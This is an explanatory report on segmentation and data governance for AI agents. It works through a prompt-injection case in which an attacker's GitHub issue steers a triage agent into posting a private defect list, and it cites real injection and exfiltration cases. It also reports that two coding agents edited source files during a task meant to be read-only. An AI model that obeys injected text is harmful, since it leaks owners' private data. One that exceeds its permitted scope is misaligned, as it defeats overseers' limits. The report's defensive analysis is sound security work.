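# Security segmentation and data governance for autonomous AI agents

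## What an AI agent is made of, and what segmentation and data governance mean

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, reading the results and deciding the next step. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. Security segmentation divides such a system into parts and enforces limits on what each part can reach. Data governance sets and enforces rules on which data an agent may read, combine, keep, pass on and delete, and on who has the authority to decide.

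Segmentation and data governance are older than language models, but agents make both harder to apply because of a weakness in the underlying model. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) traces this weakness to the model's input, where instructions and data arrive in the same stream of text and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can therefore try to give the agent orders. Prompt injection is text placed this way that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user.

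### The parts of an agent system

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, divides an agent system into the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A slightly finer division makes it easier to follow where data goes:

- The *model* turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself.
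- The *context window* is all the text the model receives at a given step: the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results so far.
- *Tools* connect the model to everything else.
- *Memory* is what the system keeps for later runs, such as preferences or summaries of old conversations.
- *Credentials* are the keys and tokens that prove to another service that a call comes from this agent.
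- The *runtime* is the ordinary software, and the machine under it, that fills the context window, holds the credentials and carries out the calls.
- *Other agents* may hand this one work, or act on what it produces.

### The issue-triage agent

An issue is a bug report or request that somebody files on a software project's page, for instance on the code-hosting site GitHub. Projects now use agents to label new issues, spot duplicates and set priorities. Microsoft (2026) built a demonstration of its security software, FIDES, around one of these agents. A stripped-down version, with four tools and no protection, is small enough to follow in full:

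- `read_issue` returns the text of a public issue, which any account holder can write.
- `read_file` returns a private file, say the team's internal list of known defects.
- `write_file` changes a file, say the team's triage log.
- `post_comment` publishes a reply under the issue, where anyone can read it.

Suppose a user reports that the program crashes at start-up. The new issue triggers the runtime, which puts the developer's instructions and the issue's number into the context window and sends them to the model. The model outputs a request to call `read_issue`. This request is only text; the runtime makes the actual call, using its GitHub credential, and adds the result to the context window. The model then requests the defect list and finds the crash there. Next, it requests calls to record the duplicate in the log and to post a comment telling the reporter that the team knows about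 the problem. If the agent has memory, the runtime saves a note for next time. A coding agent on the same project may later read the log and start on a fix.

Now suppose an attacker writes the next issue and adds a paragraph at the bottom, claiming that reports of this type need the complete defect list for comparison and asking the agent to paste the list into its reply. If the model complies, the run looks much like the previous one: `read_issue`, `read_file`, `post_comment`. But the list, including unpatched security holes, is now public. The attacker didn't steal a password or break into a machine, and the owner had permitted every call.

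In what security engineers call a confused deputy attack, someone with few privileges manipulates a program with many into doing what that person could not do directly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say that these attacks take longer to detect because the action happens under a trusted agent's identity, which makes the audit log look legitimate.

Researchers have produced this failure in working products. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes an attack on coding assistants in which an attacker posts a public issue asking for information from a private repository to be added as a comment. The failure also occurs outside software projects. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures that the American research organisation MITRE keeps up to date, includes an exercise by the security company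 Zenity. Zenity built a customer-service agent that read an email inbox, then sent messages that made the agent retrieve private customer records and send them out with its own email tool. Microsoft, whose platform the agent ran on, fixed the issue, though MITRE warns that other prompts may still work.

Such attacks appear to be rare in practice. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but an agent receives. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a project's own triage, review or build agents. One attack, from July 2026, tried to make the agent that looks for duplicate issues in Google's Gemini CLI project copy an access token to a place from which a later step could leak it. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks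 offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them. The search covered only hidden text, so it would miss an injection in plain sight, like the extra paragraph above.

### Access to tools and flows between them

Access control determines whether the agent may use a given tool. Preventing the leak requires information flow control, which regulates where information can travel rather than who may access it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this distinction. The triage agent has two sources of data and two destinations, which makes four flows.

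| | into `write_file` | into `post_comment` |
|---|---|---|
| from `read_issue` | log the report | answer the reporter |
| from `read_file` | match the log to the defect list | publish private data |

Permissions on single tools remove whole rows or columns, so no combination of the four on-off permissions removes only the bottom-right cell. Blocking `read_file` removes the bottom row, but the agent can then no longer recognise known defects. If the agent loses `post_comment`, the right-hand column disappears and nobody answers the reporter.

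The table also understates the attack. The attacker's text not only moved from one place to another but also determined which file the agent read and what the agent did with it. A rule on flows therefore has to cover both secret data reaching a public place (a breach of confidentiality) and untrusted text steering an action (a breach of integrity). Even the flow in the top-left cell can be harmful, because the coding agent reads the log. An instruction copied there from an issue could influence that agent, which has different tools.

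The owner does want a little information to pass through the bottom-right cell, such as "We know about this crash," which comes from the private list. People who set up agents already write such rules in ordinary English. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of agent instructions on GitHub, includes a review agent whose instructions let it use a contributor's status as "a private signal" but forbid it to reveal that status in a public comment. Another example, from a Microsoft Azure repository, requires the agent to treat issue text as untrusted and never execute instructions found in it. These rules are sensible, but they sit in the same context window as the attacker's text, and enforcing them depends on the model the attacker is trying to mislead.

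### Segmentation and validation in MITRE ATLAS

In its countermeasure "Segmentation of AI Agent Components" (AML.M0032), MITRE calls for security boundaries around an agent's tools and data sources to stop a compromise from spreading. The methods listed are API access (going through a defined programming interface), container isolation, sandboxes for running code, and limits on how often the agent may call a tool. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts the files, network and system functions a program can use. MITRE says operators should build it from a clean base image before every run.

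Starting each run of the triage agent from a clean image removes any malicious program left behind by an earlier hijacked run, and a call limit caps how many comments a single run can post. Neither control prevents the leak, which needs only one comment. The leak also stays inside the boundary that AML.M0032 describes, because the agent's job includes both reading the defect list and replying to issues.

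Segmentation is most useful after an attacker has gained access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer-support tickets. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up. Because little separates this agent from the others, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. Enforced limits between the agents would have confined the damage to support tickets.

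The neighbouring entry, AML.M0033, covers data that crosses a boundary. MITRE recommends validating the inputs and outputs of an agent's tools and data sources by using a common data format, checking them against a schema (a fixed description of which fields are allowed), checking for leaks of sensitive information, and removing injections or unsafe code. Validation should take place outside the agent, presumably because a model that has just followed an attacker's instruction can't reliably check its own output.

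In a small test of this idea on the input side, Nakibly and Babo removed HTML comments, the invisible notes that held nearly all the hidden text in the GitHub census, and no model carried out any of the attacks. Removing comments is easy and closes that hiding place completely, but it does nothing about instructions in visible text. On the output side, the triage agent could be prevented from writing its own replies. If `post_comment` accepts only an issue number and a choice among five stock replies, an attacker can still provoke the wrong reply but can no longer make the agent post the defect list. The drawback is that the agent cannot explain anything to the person who reported the issue.

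### Who decides, and how much one failure costs

Neither ATLAS entry specifies which data should cross. That decision belongs to data governance, which must determine, for example, that the existence of a known defect may become public but its details may not. NIST assigns the decision to the owners or stewards of the information, who give guidance at the points where systems enforce policy. *Agentic AI addendum background*, from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, places decision rights, privacy, records obligations, access controls and auditability in a layer that applies across the whole agent system. An agent's memory needs such decisions too. MITRE advises operators to define how long memories last, record the source of every update and keep known good versions, so that they can undo a poisoned entry.

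Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task requires. MITRE concludes from this that an agent acting on a person's behalf should hold no permission the person lacks. For the triage agent, least privilege limits `read_file` to one defect list rather than the whole private storage, and `post_comment` to the current issue rather than every issue. It cannot remove any of the four tools, because the task requires them all.

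The change reduces the blast radius, which is the damage that one compromised component can do. A hijacked run can now publish only one private file, whereas before it could publish any of them. An estimate of the blast radius must also include anything that trusts the agent's output, such as the coding agent downstream.

Zero trust is a security approach that verifies every request, whatever its origin, and assumes that some part of the system is already compromised. In the NIST publication *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) describe its aim as accurate, least-privilege decisions, which grant each request only the access it needs. A policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. Behind the enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, where everything is trusted on the basis of the last check.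 This zone should be as small as possible. Their example is an airport boarding area, where passengers and staff mix freely once they have passed the security checkpoint.

That helps against an impostor posing as the triage agent, but less when the real agent, using its own credentials, makes a permitted request for a bad reason. Policies in this architecture can take unusual behaviour into account, but the leaking run consists of the agent's usual calls in their usual order. Rose and colleagues also limit their principles to work inside an organisation or with its partners, and exclude anonymous public processes, a category that includes a public issue tracker.

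### Four places for a boundary

**Network and operating system.** A boundary at this level restricts file access, processes and egress (network traffic leaving a protected environment). It can stop the triage agent from contacting an attacker's server. It could also have limited the Gemini CLI attack, because a shell command cannot copy a token that the runtime makes inaccessible to it. But the agent needs access to GitHub, so this boundary would not stop it from leaking the defect list in a GitHub comment.

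**Tool call.** A policy engine is software outside the model that allows or refuses each call by fixed rules, which can depend on the tool's name and arguments. It might refuse comments on other projects, or refuse `post_comment` once `read_file` has run. The second rule would stop the leak, but it would also block every useful reply about a known defect. MITRE suggests restricting tools, or asking a person to confirm, once untrusted data enters the context window. The triage agent begins every run by reading untrusted data, so the restriction would apply from the start. A blunter policy forbids any one agent from combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

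**Data label.** This check depends on labels attached to the data. A confidentiality label marks who may receive a piece of data, and an integrity label marks whether it comes from a trusted source. In Microsoft's documentation for FIDES, `post_comment` has a ceiling of "public", so calls to it are blocked when the context is private. This check can single out the bottom-right cell of the table if the labels are preserved when the model mixes all its input together.

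**Organisation.** If an outside company hosts the model, the defect list leaves the project owner's organisation as soon as the runtime sends the context window to the model after `read_file` returns, before anyone posts a comment. Contracts govern this transfer more than software does, though a stranger who opens an issue has signed none. NIST notes that transfers between organisations may require an agreement on how the parties enforce the flow. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum statements whole AI lifecycle* tells Australian agencies to define accountability for data that passes to or from third-party systems, including other parties' agents.

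## The Agentic Trust Framework and a self-assessment against it

*The Agentic Trust Framework* is an open specification for governing AI agents, with segmentation and data governance as two of its five elements. Josh Woodruff, founder of MassiveScale.AI, wrote it. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that issues security guidance for cloud computing and AI, published it in February 2026 under a Creative Commons licence, so anyone may reuse and adapt it with credit.

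Woodruff applies zero trust to agents: each one has to earn trust through its record, and its operator keeps checking. He attaches a plain question to each element (two, for data governance) and gives each element five requirements, 25 in all:

- *Identity* ("Who are you?"). Every agent has a unique identifier tied to cryptographic credentials, a documented owner and purpose, and a machine-readable list of its capabilities.
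- *Behaviour* ("What are you doing?"). The system logs each action under the agent's identity, keeps a baseline of normal operation, flags departures from it and can retrieve the rationale for a decision.
- *Data governance* ("What are you eating? What are you serving?"). Checks apply to everything the agent takes in and everything it puts out.
- *Segmentation* ("Where can you go?"). The agent can reach only what its task requires, and limits apply to how much it can do there.
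- *Incident response* ("What if you go rogue?"). A circuit breaker halts the agent after repeated failures, and a kill switch lets a person stop it in under a second. Operators can also revoke its sessions, undo actions where possible and reduce its autonomy.

The framework also maps its controls to existing compliance regimes, including the EU AI Act. Its institutional backing has grown since February. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) reports an agreement to transfer stewardship of the framework to the Alliance's AI security foundation, while Woodruff continues to lead development. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), released in June, keeps the five elements and the four levels of autonomy described below.

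### Ten requirements and three build phases

Woodruff divides the building work into three phases. Phase 1 should put an agent into production in two to three weeks, provided the agent only observes or waits for human approval. Phase 2 takes four to six weeks and supports agents that act first and notify people afterwards. Phase 3 takes eight to twelve weeks and supports full autonomy within an approved domain. The table lists the tools he recommends in each phase for the segmentation requirements (the first five rows) and the data governance requirements (the last five). A dash means he recommends nothing specific.

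| Requirement | What it demands | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource allowlist | List every permitted resource | Allowlist in a configuration file | Policies by role | Policy as code, API gateway |
| Action boundaries | List every permitted action | Allowlist in a configuration file | Policies by role | Policy as code, API gateway |
| Rate limiting | Cap operations per time period | – | Rate limits | API gateway |
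| Transaction limits | Cap the impact of a single action | – | – | – |
| Blast radius containment | Cap cumulative impact and knock-on effects | – | – | – |
| Schema validation | Check the structure and types of inputs | Schema checks | Schema checks | Data-quality checks |
| Injection prevention | Detect prompt injection and other hostile inputs | – | – | – |
| Personal data protection | Detect and mask personal and health data | Text patterns for obvious cases | Dedicated detection | Dedicated detection, custom classification |
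| Output validation | Check outputs against an expected structure and content policies | – | Output filter | Output filter |
| Data lineage | Track where data came from as it moves through the agent | – | – | – |

An allowlist specifies the permitted items, and the system blocks everything else. Policy as code means writing the rules in files that a team can test and review like any other software. An API gateway is a server that all calls pass through, so it can count them and reject some.

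None of the three phases includes a tool for four of the requirements: transaction limits, blast radius containment, injection prevention and data lineage. Woodruff's implementation notes for the two elements leave out the same four. An implementer could therefore complete every phase as written and still lack the controls that matter most once an attacker has steered the agent. The requirements still apply, but the implementer has to work out how to meet them.

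The framework also contains a week-by-week building order that is hard to reconcile with the phases. Identity and rate limiting come in week 1, input checks and output filtering in week 2, monitoring in week 3, resource boundaries in week 4, and the kill switch in week 5. A team that followed this order and met the phase 1 target would have an agent in production before it had finished the resource boundaries or the kill switch.

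An allowlist also depends on the software behind it being sound. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), published by Invicti, a security testing vendor, describes an agent with legitimate access to an accounts API. Even with correct permissions, the agent can fetch another customer's data by changing the account number in the request, because the API never checks whether the caller may see that account.

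### The issue-triage agent under the framework

To apply segmentation to the issue-triage agent, its owner would first list three resources: the project's public issues, the private defect list and the triage log. The owner would then list the agent's four tools as its actions, and might set a rate limit of 30 comments an hour.

When the attacker's issue arrives, each call in the leak uses a permitted action on a permitted resource, and one comment is far below the hourly limit. The defect list becomes public even though all three controls work as the owner configured them.

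A transaction limit could reduce the damage if the owner found a sensible measure of impact. Suppose a comment is limited to 500 characters and each entry in the defect list takes about 100. One hijacked comment would then reveal five defects instead of all of them, though even five may be too many if they are unpatched security holes. The attacker could still collect up to 150 an hour by opening more issues, until a cap on cumulative impact stopped the agent.

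That leaves data governance. Schema validation can confirm that an issue has a title, an author and a body, but the attacker's paragraph passes because the body is free text. Personal data protection can miss a secret such as a description of a software fault, which need not mention any person. The owner can then only try to detect the injection in the input or the secret in the output.

Woodruff himself gives a reason to doubt that input detection can be complete. *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (Woodruff, 2026) cites forthcoming work by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who told a conference panel that he had a mathematical proof. According to Woodruff, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Woodruff concludes that organisations should design for resilience, and he counts three of his five elements (behaviour, segmentation and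 incident response) as measures for after prevention fails.

This conclusion is reasonable for many attacks but helps little with this one. Segmentation permits the leak. The agent's calls look normal to behaviour monitoring, although an unusually long comment might raise an alert. Incident response begins only once the comment is public, and deleting it does not remove copies people have already made. Most of the protection has to come from data governance, which falls on the preventive side of Woodruff's division.

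The owner could check outgoing comments by comparing each draft with the defect list and blocking any that shares a sentence with it. This would catch a pasted list but miss a translated or paraphrased one. A looser comparison would catch more of those, but it would also start to block comments the owner wants the agent to post, such as "We know about this crash." The framework permits a stricter design in which the agent can post only stock replies, but a simple content filter could also satisfy the wording of its output validation requirement.

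Data lineage is the requirement closest to the actual problem. If a reliable record showed that part of a draft comment came from the defect list, a policy engine could use it to refuse the call. However, the framework only requires the system to track the data. FIDES adds a check of the lineage record before a tool call.

None of the 25 requirements forbids an agent from combining private data, untrusted text and the ability to act, although Woodruff repeats security researcher Ken Huang's warning about that combination.

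### Four levels of autonomy and five gates

In the framework, an agent's level determines how much it may do on its own. Woodruff presents this as his main innovation. He names the levels after jobs because he wants security teams to think of agents as digital employees.

An *Intern* reads data and writes reports for people, but cannot change records or send messages. The triage agent would lose `write_file` and `post_comment` at this level, so it could still sort new issues for the team but could not leak the defect list to the public. A *Junior* agent drafts comments and log entries, and a person approves each one before it takes effect. A *Senior* agent carries out approved types of action on its own and tells people afterwards. Woodruff's examples of Senior work include resolving routine IT tickets, which is close to what the triage agent does. A *Principal* runs its whole domain, brings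 only unusual cases to people, coordinates other agents and can request extra privileges for a limited time.

The lower levels are safe only if software enforces them. In March 2026 RuleMesh, a company that sells machine-readable regulatory requirements, asked three coding agents to check a web application against 118 requirements from the EU's data protection law. It intended the task to be read-only, but two of the agents edited source files, according to RuleMesh's *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026). The sample is tiny and RuleMesh has a product to promote, but the result illustrates a distinction that Invicti also makes between instructions, which influence what a model tries to do, and permissions, which limit what it can do.

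RuleMesh also describes when each data governance requirement becomes mandatory. Personal data protection applies at every level, schema validation and injection prevention from Junior upwards, output validation from Senior upwards, and data lineage only at Principal. Under this scheme, the triage agent could post comments unsupervised as a Senior without any record of which private file the text came from.

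To move up a level, an agent must pass five gates: performance, security validation, business value, incident record and governance sign-off. The performance gate has three measures.

| | Promotion to Junior | Promotion to Senior | Promotion to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time at the level below | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accuracy | – | over 95% | over 99% |
| Availability | over 99% | over 99.5% | over 99.9% |
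| Security validation | Vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | Also a penetration test | Also adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success metrics, baseline, stakeholder sign-off | Also a return-on-investment calculation | Same as for Senior |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | Also root causes analysed and fixes verified | Same as for Senior |
| Governance sign-off | Technical and business owners | Also the security team | Also the risk committee |

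An agent needs at least 14 weeks to rise from Intern to Principal, but demotion can be much faster. According to RuleMesh, a critical incident sends an agent at any level back to Intern, and three minor incidents within an evaluation period lower it by one level. A change to the underlying model restarts the whole evaluation. This rule makes sense because a record earned with one model is weak evidence of how the next will behave, but it is a burden for anyone who rents a model from a vendor that regularly retires old versions.

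### What the gates measure

The framework's gate table requires accuracy of over 95 per cent for promotion to Senior, but its description of the Junior level requires a recommendation acceptance rate of over 95 per cent. The two measures can differ a great deal because a person can accept a wrong recommendation.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers accept every correct recommendation, the acceptance rate is 1 − *ed*. Suppose an agent gets 10 per cent of its recommendations wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the errors accepts 91 per cent of the recommendations, so the agent stays at Junior. A tired reviewer who catches 40 per cent of them accepts 96 per cent, and the agent passes. Woodruff lists approval fatigue, which would inflate the acceptance rate in this way, among the main risks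 at the Junior level. Rechecking a random sample of approved recommendations would give a better estimate of accuracy, but the gates don't require it.

His one practical example has the same weakness. After a near miss with an over-privileged automation, an unnamed healthcare IT team ran an agent as an Intern for two weeks and then as a Junior for four. People approved more than 95 per cent of its recommendations without changes. Woodruff also credits the trial with clear ownership, auditable logs and faster operations. He does not report how many of the approved recommendations were right, and his account ends before the agent acts on its own.

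The performance gate also sets a minimum time but no minimum number of decisions. An agent on a quiet project might handle 40 issues in eight weeks and get them all right, but an agent with a true error rate of 7 per cent would do the same about one time in twenty. To rule out an error rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the owner would need to see about 300 correct decisions in a row.

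Larger samples of ordinary work would reveal little about how agents respond to attacks, because ordinary work hardly ever includes one. At the average rate in Nakibly and Babo's GitHub census, a triage agent that read 1,000 issues on its way to Principal would have roughly a 1 in 3,300 chance of encountering a hidden attack. Visible injections would raise the chance of encountering some kind of attack, and a prominent project would attract more attacks than average. But most agents would still pass the incident gate without ever having faced an attacker, so their clean records would be almost no evidence of how they would respond to one.

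Adversarial testing would supply the missing evidence, but the framework requires it only for promotion to Principal, and a Senior agent already acts without prior human approval. The triage agent could therefore begin posting its own comments after a vulnerability assessment, a configuration audit and a penetration test. A penetration tester might well try prompt injection, but testers traditionally look for ways to break into a system, and this attacker only has to file an issue. It would make more sense to require adversarial testing for promotion to Senior, when human approval ends.

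Charles Carrington, founder of the identity company Attribit-ID, objects to the idea of an earned record itself. *The CSA Agentic Trust Framework* calls the specification the most operationally complete one available, but argues that its trust mechanism detects deviations only after the agent has acted. An agent's behaviour depends on what is in its context window, so three tool calls after a valid login it may be using the same credential to carry out an attacker's instructions. The comparison with employees is weakest here. Eight good weeks help a manager predict how a person will behave in the ninth, but one paragraph in an issue can redirect an agent that has behaved well for a year.

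Carrington would put the agent in a network that blocks all outgoing traffic except through a proxy that the agent cannot see or switch off. He faults the framework for leaving this isolation to the implementer. Like other network boundaries, his design would not stop the triage leak unless the proxy could recognise the secret in the text of a comment.

He also points out that the levels apply to individual agents and don't cover short-lived sub-agents. A Principal might start dozens of these for single tasks, and none of them would have passed a gate.

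### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Yami observes in *Implementing the Agentic Trust Framework* that the framework was released as documentation without running code. According to Woodruff, two groups had built implementations without being asked within 30 days of publication. One was Yami's organisation, Berlin AI Labs, which claimed 12 deployed services. The other implementation, the Agent Governance Toolkit, was built by a senior architect at Microsoft, and Microsoft now hosts it on GitHub.

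The toolkit is a policy engine with a good deal of supporting software. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, which sets out the tests an implementation must pass, requires the engine to intercept every tool call before execution and to make the same decision whenever the input and policy are the same. If policy evaluation fails, the engine must refuse the call. No language model takes part in these decisions, so an attacker cannot get an exception through persuasive wording. Woodruff reports an 11-day run in which 11 agents generated more than 7,000 decisions, each in under a millisecond. Those figures suggest that checking every call need not slow an agent down, but they do not measure how many of the decisions were right.

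In April 2026 Microsoft rated version 3.1.0 of the toolkit against version 0.9.0 of the framework, with Senior as the target level. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) opens with a disclaimer that it is an internal self-assessment, not a certification or an outside audit. An official outside audit may not have been available. Carrington writes that MassiveScale.AI has announced an assessment and a certification programme for the framework, both of which still had only waiting lists.

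Microsoft rates all five segmentation requirements as fully met:

- For the resource allowlist, it cites lists of permitted tools and tool servers, and an egress policy that allows or denies whole internet domains.
- For action boundaries, it cites rules that allow, deny or audit an action, some of which depend on the context of execution.
- For rate limiting, it cites limiters in several parts of the toolkit.
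- For transaction limits, it cites a cost guard, a maximum number of tool calls and budgets for the context window.
- For blast radius containment, it cites four rings of privilege, isolation in containers and a detector for failures that spread from one agent to another.

This evidence consists of the names of software components and their locations in the code. It shows that Microsoft has written something for each requirement and helps a buyer inspect it, but it includes no measurements of how well the components work. The entry for transaction limits also overstates how well the controls meet the requirement. The framework requires a cap on the impact of each action, but most of the cited controls count calls or money. A comment that contains the defect list costs about as much as a harmless comment of the same length, so neither those controls nor the domain-level egress policy can distinguish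 between them.

The data governance ratings are more mixed. Microsoft considers schema validation, injection prevention and output validation fully met. For injection prevention, it cites more than a dozen detection patterns, a scanner for poisoned tools and a guard on the agent's memory, again without saying what share of attacks they catch. For output validation, it cites a component that scores content quality, which might give a high score to a fluent, accurate copy of the defect list.

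The toolkit only partly meets the requirement for personal data protection because it searches for fixed text patterns. These can find a credential or an identification number with a predictable format, but they often miss a name or a medical detail in an ordinary sentence. Microsoft recommends adding a trained model that recognises these details.

Data lineage is also partial, because the toolkit records what the agent did in each run but not where datasets came from. After the triage leak, the owner should be able to see from that record that the agent read the defect list and then posted a comment. This would help an investigator but would come too late to protect the list.

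The totals in Microsoft's self-assessment don't match its detailed ratings. Microsoft reports 18 requirements fully met and seven partially met, but the detailed ratings include only six partially met, so the number fully met should be 19. The counts for each element also give six partially met: one in identity, two in behaviour, two in data governance, none in segmentation and one in incident response. The table of gaps has a seventh row, but it concerns a weaker signing method in the toolkit's .NET version, which isn't one of the framework's 25 requirements. The miscount makes the toolkit look slightly worse than the detailed ratings do.

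By contrast, Microsoft overstates its coverage of lineage. It rates lineage as partial, then includes it in a list of Principal-level requirements and marks the whole list as met. In the next sentence, it says that the toolkit partially addresses the Principal level. Microsoft also claims to meet "all 25 MUST requirements for Senior level", although it assigns four of the 25 (lineage, state rollback, transaction limits and blast radius containment) to Principal.

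Microsoft's conformance page omits these qualifications, summarizing the self-assessment as "25/25 requirements, Senior maturity" without mentioning partial items. The page also describes a separate set of tests, in nine files, which check implementations against Microsoft's own specifications for the toolkit. Passing them is stronger evidence than a list of components, because a test can fail, but it is evidence of conformance to those specifications, not to the Agentic Trust Framework. The conformance levels also need careful reading, because Microsoft places the .NET version at the middle of three levels, which covers six specifications, but lists .NET tests for only two of them.

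An owner could probably use the toolkit to protect the triage agent better than the framework requires. The policy engine can allow, deny or modify a call, or hold it for human approval. If the context-dependent rules can take earlier calls into account, the owner could have the engine hold every comment that the agent drafts after opening the defect list. The agent would still answer other issues by itself, but for known defects it would work as a Junior again. The protection would then depend on a maintainer reading each draft carefully.

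## Anthropic's zero trust guide and isolation in infrastructure

The Agentic Trust Framework leaves isolating an agent to whoever deploys it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a guide to doing this in May 2026. The announcement, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), starts from the claim that AI models have cut the time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it from months to hours. Anthropic also warns that ordinary access controls won't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds, as happens in the triage leak.

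### Impossible or only tedious

The guide proposes judging any security control by whether it makes an attack impossible or only tedious. Dick Hardt, who wrote the OAuth 2.0 standard for granting software access to online accounts, considers this test the guide's strongest idea. Hardt (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test* that Anthropic counts extra network hops, rate limits, unusual port numbers and codes sent by text message as only tedious. These controls used to wear out human attackers, but software can easily keep trying. Anthropic prefers controls that remove a capability, for example by leaving no network path.

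By this test, the triage agent's hourly comment limit only makes an attack tedious. Removing `read_file` is the kind of control Anthropic prefers, but the agent needs that tool for its job.

In *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, the security author Rick Howard (2026) doubts that friction has lost its value, because attackers also have to pay for the models they use and their budgets run out. This is a fair point about an AI system that probes a network for days, but it has less force against prompt injection, where the attacker writes one paragraph and the victim pays for the model that reads it. Howard also complains that the guide has no named authors or references, and he corrects its claim that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027, since there is no such single deadline.

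The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports a related distinction in the guide. Hard boundaries are limits that software enforces regardless of what the model does, while soft boundaries work only if the model follows them. Rate limits are listed as hard boundaries, although they count only as friction under Anthropic's test. The two classifications are compatible because they concern different dangers. An hourly cap reliably stops a malfunctioning agent from posting thousands of comments, but it doesn't prevent a single comment from leaking data.

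### Identity before network

Anthropic treats identity-based isolation as the primary way to separate agents and services, with network segmentation as a backstop. *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), from Pomerium, which sells access-control software, explains that an attacker who gets through a network boundary can use any service behind it that accepts calls from anyone. Each service should therefore accept connections only from callers listed in its own policy.

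On the software project, the server that stores the triage log would accept entries from the triage agent and refuse them from a compromised build machine on the same network. The server that holds the defect list and the service that posts comments would also accept the triage agent. Their identity checks both succeed during the leak because the hijacked agent is still the triage agent.

The guide grades its controls in three tiers. Pomerium's summary includes these:

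| | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identifiers, short-lived tokens | Certificates, with both ends of a connection proving who they are | Identity tied to secure hardware |
| Access | Permissions by role, everything else denied | Permissions that also depend on context, with temporary increases | A fresh decision at every action, access that expires with the task |
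| Isolation | Identity-based isolation | A sandbox for each agent | Confidential computing, which protects data in memory even from the host machine |
| Inputs and outputs | Format and pattern checks | Filters for known attacks and for meaning | Trained classifiers, human approval |

Sources disagree on the names of the guide's three tiers. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, as does *Zero Trust for AI Agents* by the data security company Varonis. Pomerium uses Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, as do Sprinto's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents* and IDSA's *Enforcing Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*. The full guide very probably uses Pomerium's names, because Pomerium quotes a sentence from the guide saying that the Advanced tier is expected to "become Enterprise standard as the space evolves", which only makes sense with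 those names. Few readers can check this, since the freely available PDF contains only eight of the guide's 34 pages and ends before the tier tables, according to an anonymous set of reading notes, also titled *Zero Trust for AI Agents*. A contract that refers to the "Advanced" tier should specify which set of names it uses, because Advanced is the middle tier in the announcement and the highest in Pomerium's version.

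Sandboxes appear only in the middle tier, so an agent that runs generated code directly on its server could meet the lowest tier. Pomerium notes that Anthropic considers that tier sufficient only for small teams.

### Hardt's objection

Hardt argues that Anthropic's recommended credentials fail Anthropic's own test. The lowest tier replaces permanent keys with short-lived tokens, but these are still bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. A token that expires in minutes limits what a thief can do and makes an attack tedious, but it doesn't prevent the theft. Hardt would instead have the agent sign each request with a private key that can't leave its machine, so there would be no credential to steal. He promotes a rival protocol, AAuth, that works this way, but his argument holds regardless.

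Signed requests would not protect the triage agent, however, because the hijacked agent would sign its own calls.

Hardt also objects to what a permission covers. In Anthropic's model, a permission allows an agent to use a tool, and the software checks the details of each call only for malformed or suspicious input. Hardt wants the permission to specify those details, for example by letting an agent move at most $3,000, to one payee, once, before Friday. *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, an essay from the newsletter Agentic Mesh, similarly proposes that an authority outside the agent issue a short-lived grant for one operation, with limits on its resources and parameters. A separate program would check the grant before carrying out the operation. An agent that passed part of its task to another would pass on a narrower grant.

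This is an improvement for payments, because a rule can limit the amount and the payee, which are the source of the danger. It helps less with comments, where the danger is in the text. An agent permitted to post only one comment, under issue 412 and within five minutes, couldn't post under any other issue, but it could still put the defect list in that comment.

### One tool call through a Kubernetes cluster

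Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs in containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) sets out a reference architecture for agents that help run these clusters. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent's choice of tools and arguments, so every control must work regardless of what the model does.

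In Podala Narasimha's example, an alert reports rising errors in the checkout service of a payments system. One agent, the reader, reads the logs with read-only tools and writes a structured summary. Another, the planner, receives the summary but never the raw logs, where an attacker could have left instructions. The planner decides to restart the checkout service.

The planner needs an identity before it can make any requests, so it runs under its own service account, a type of account for software. It uses short-lived credentials instead of a stored key, and its role in the cloud provider's system allows it to call only the language model. When an agent works on a person's behalf, the architecture swaps that person's token for a narrower one that identifies both the person and the agent. The tool then allows only actions that both are permitted to take.

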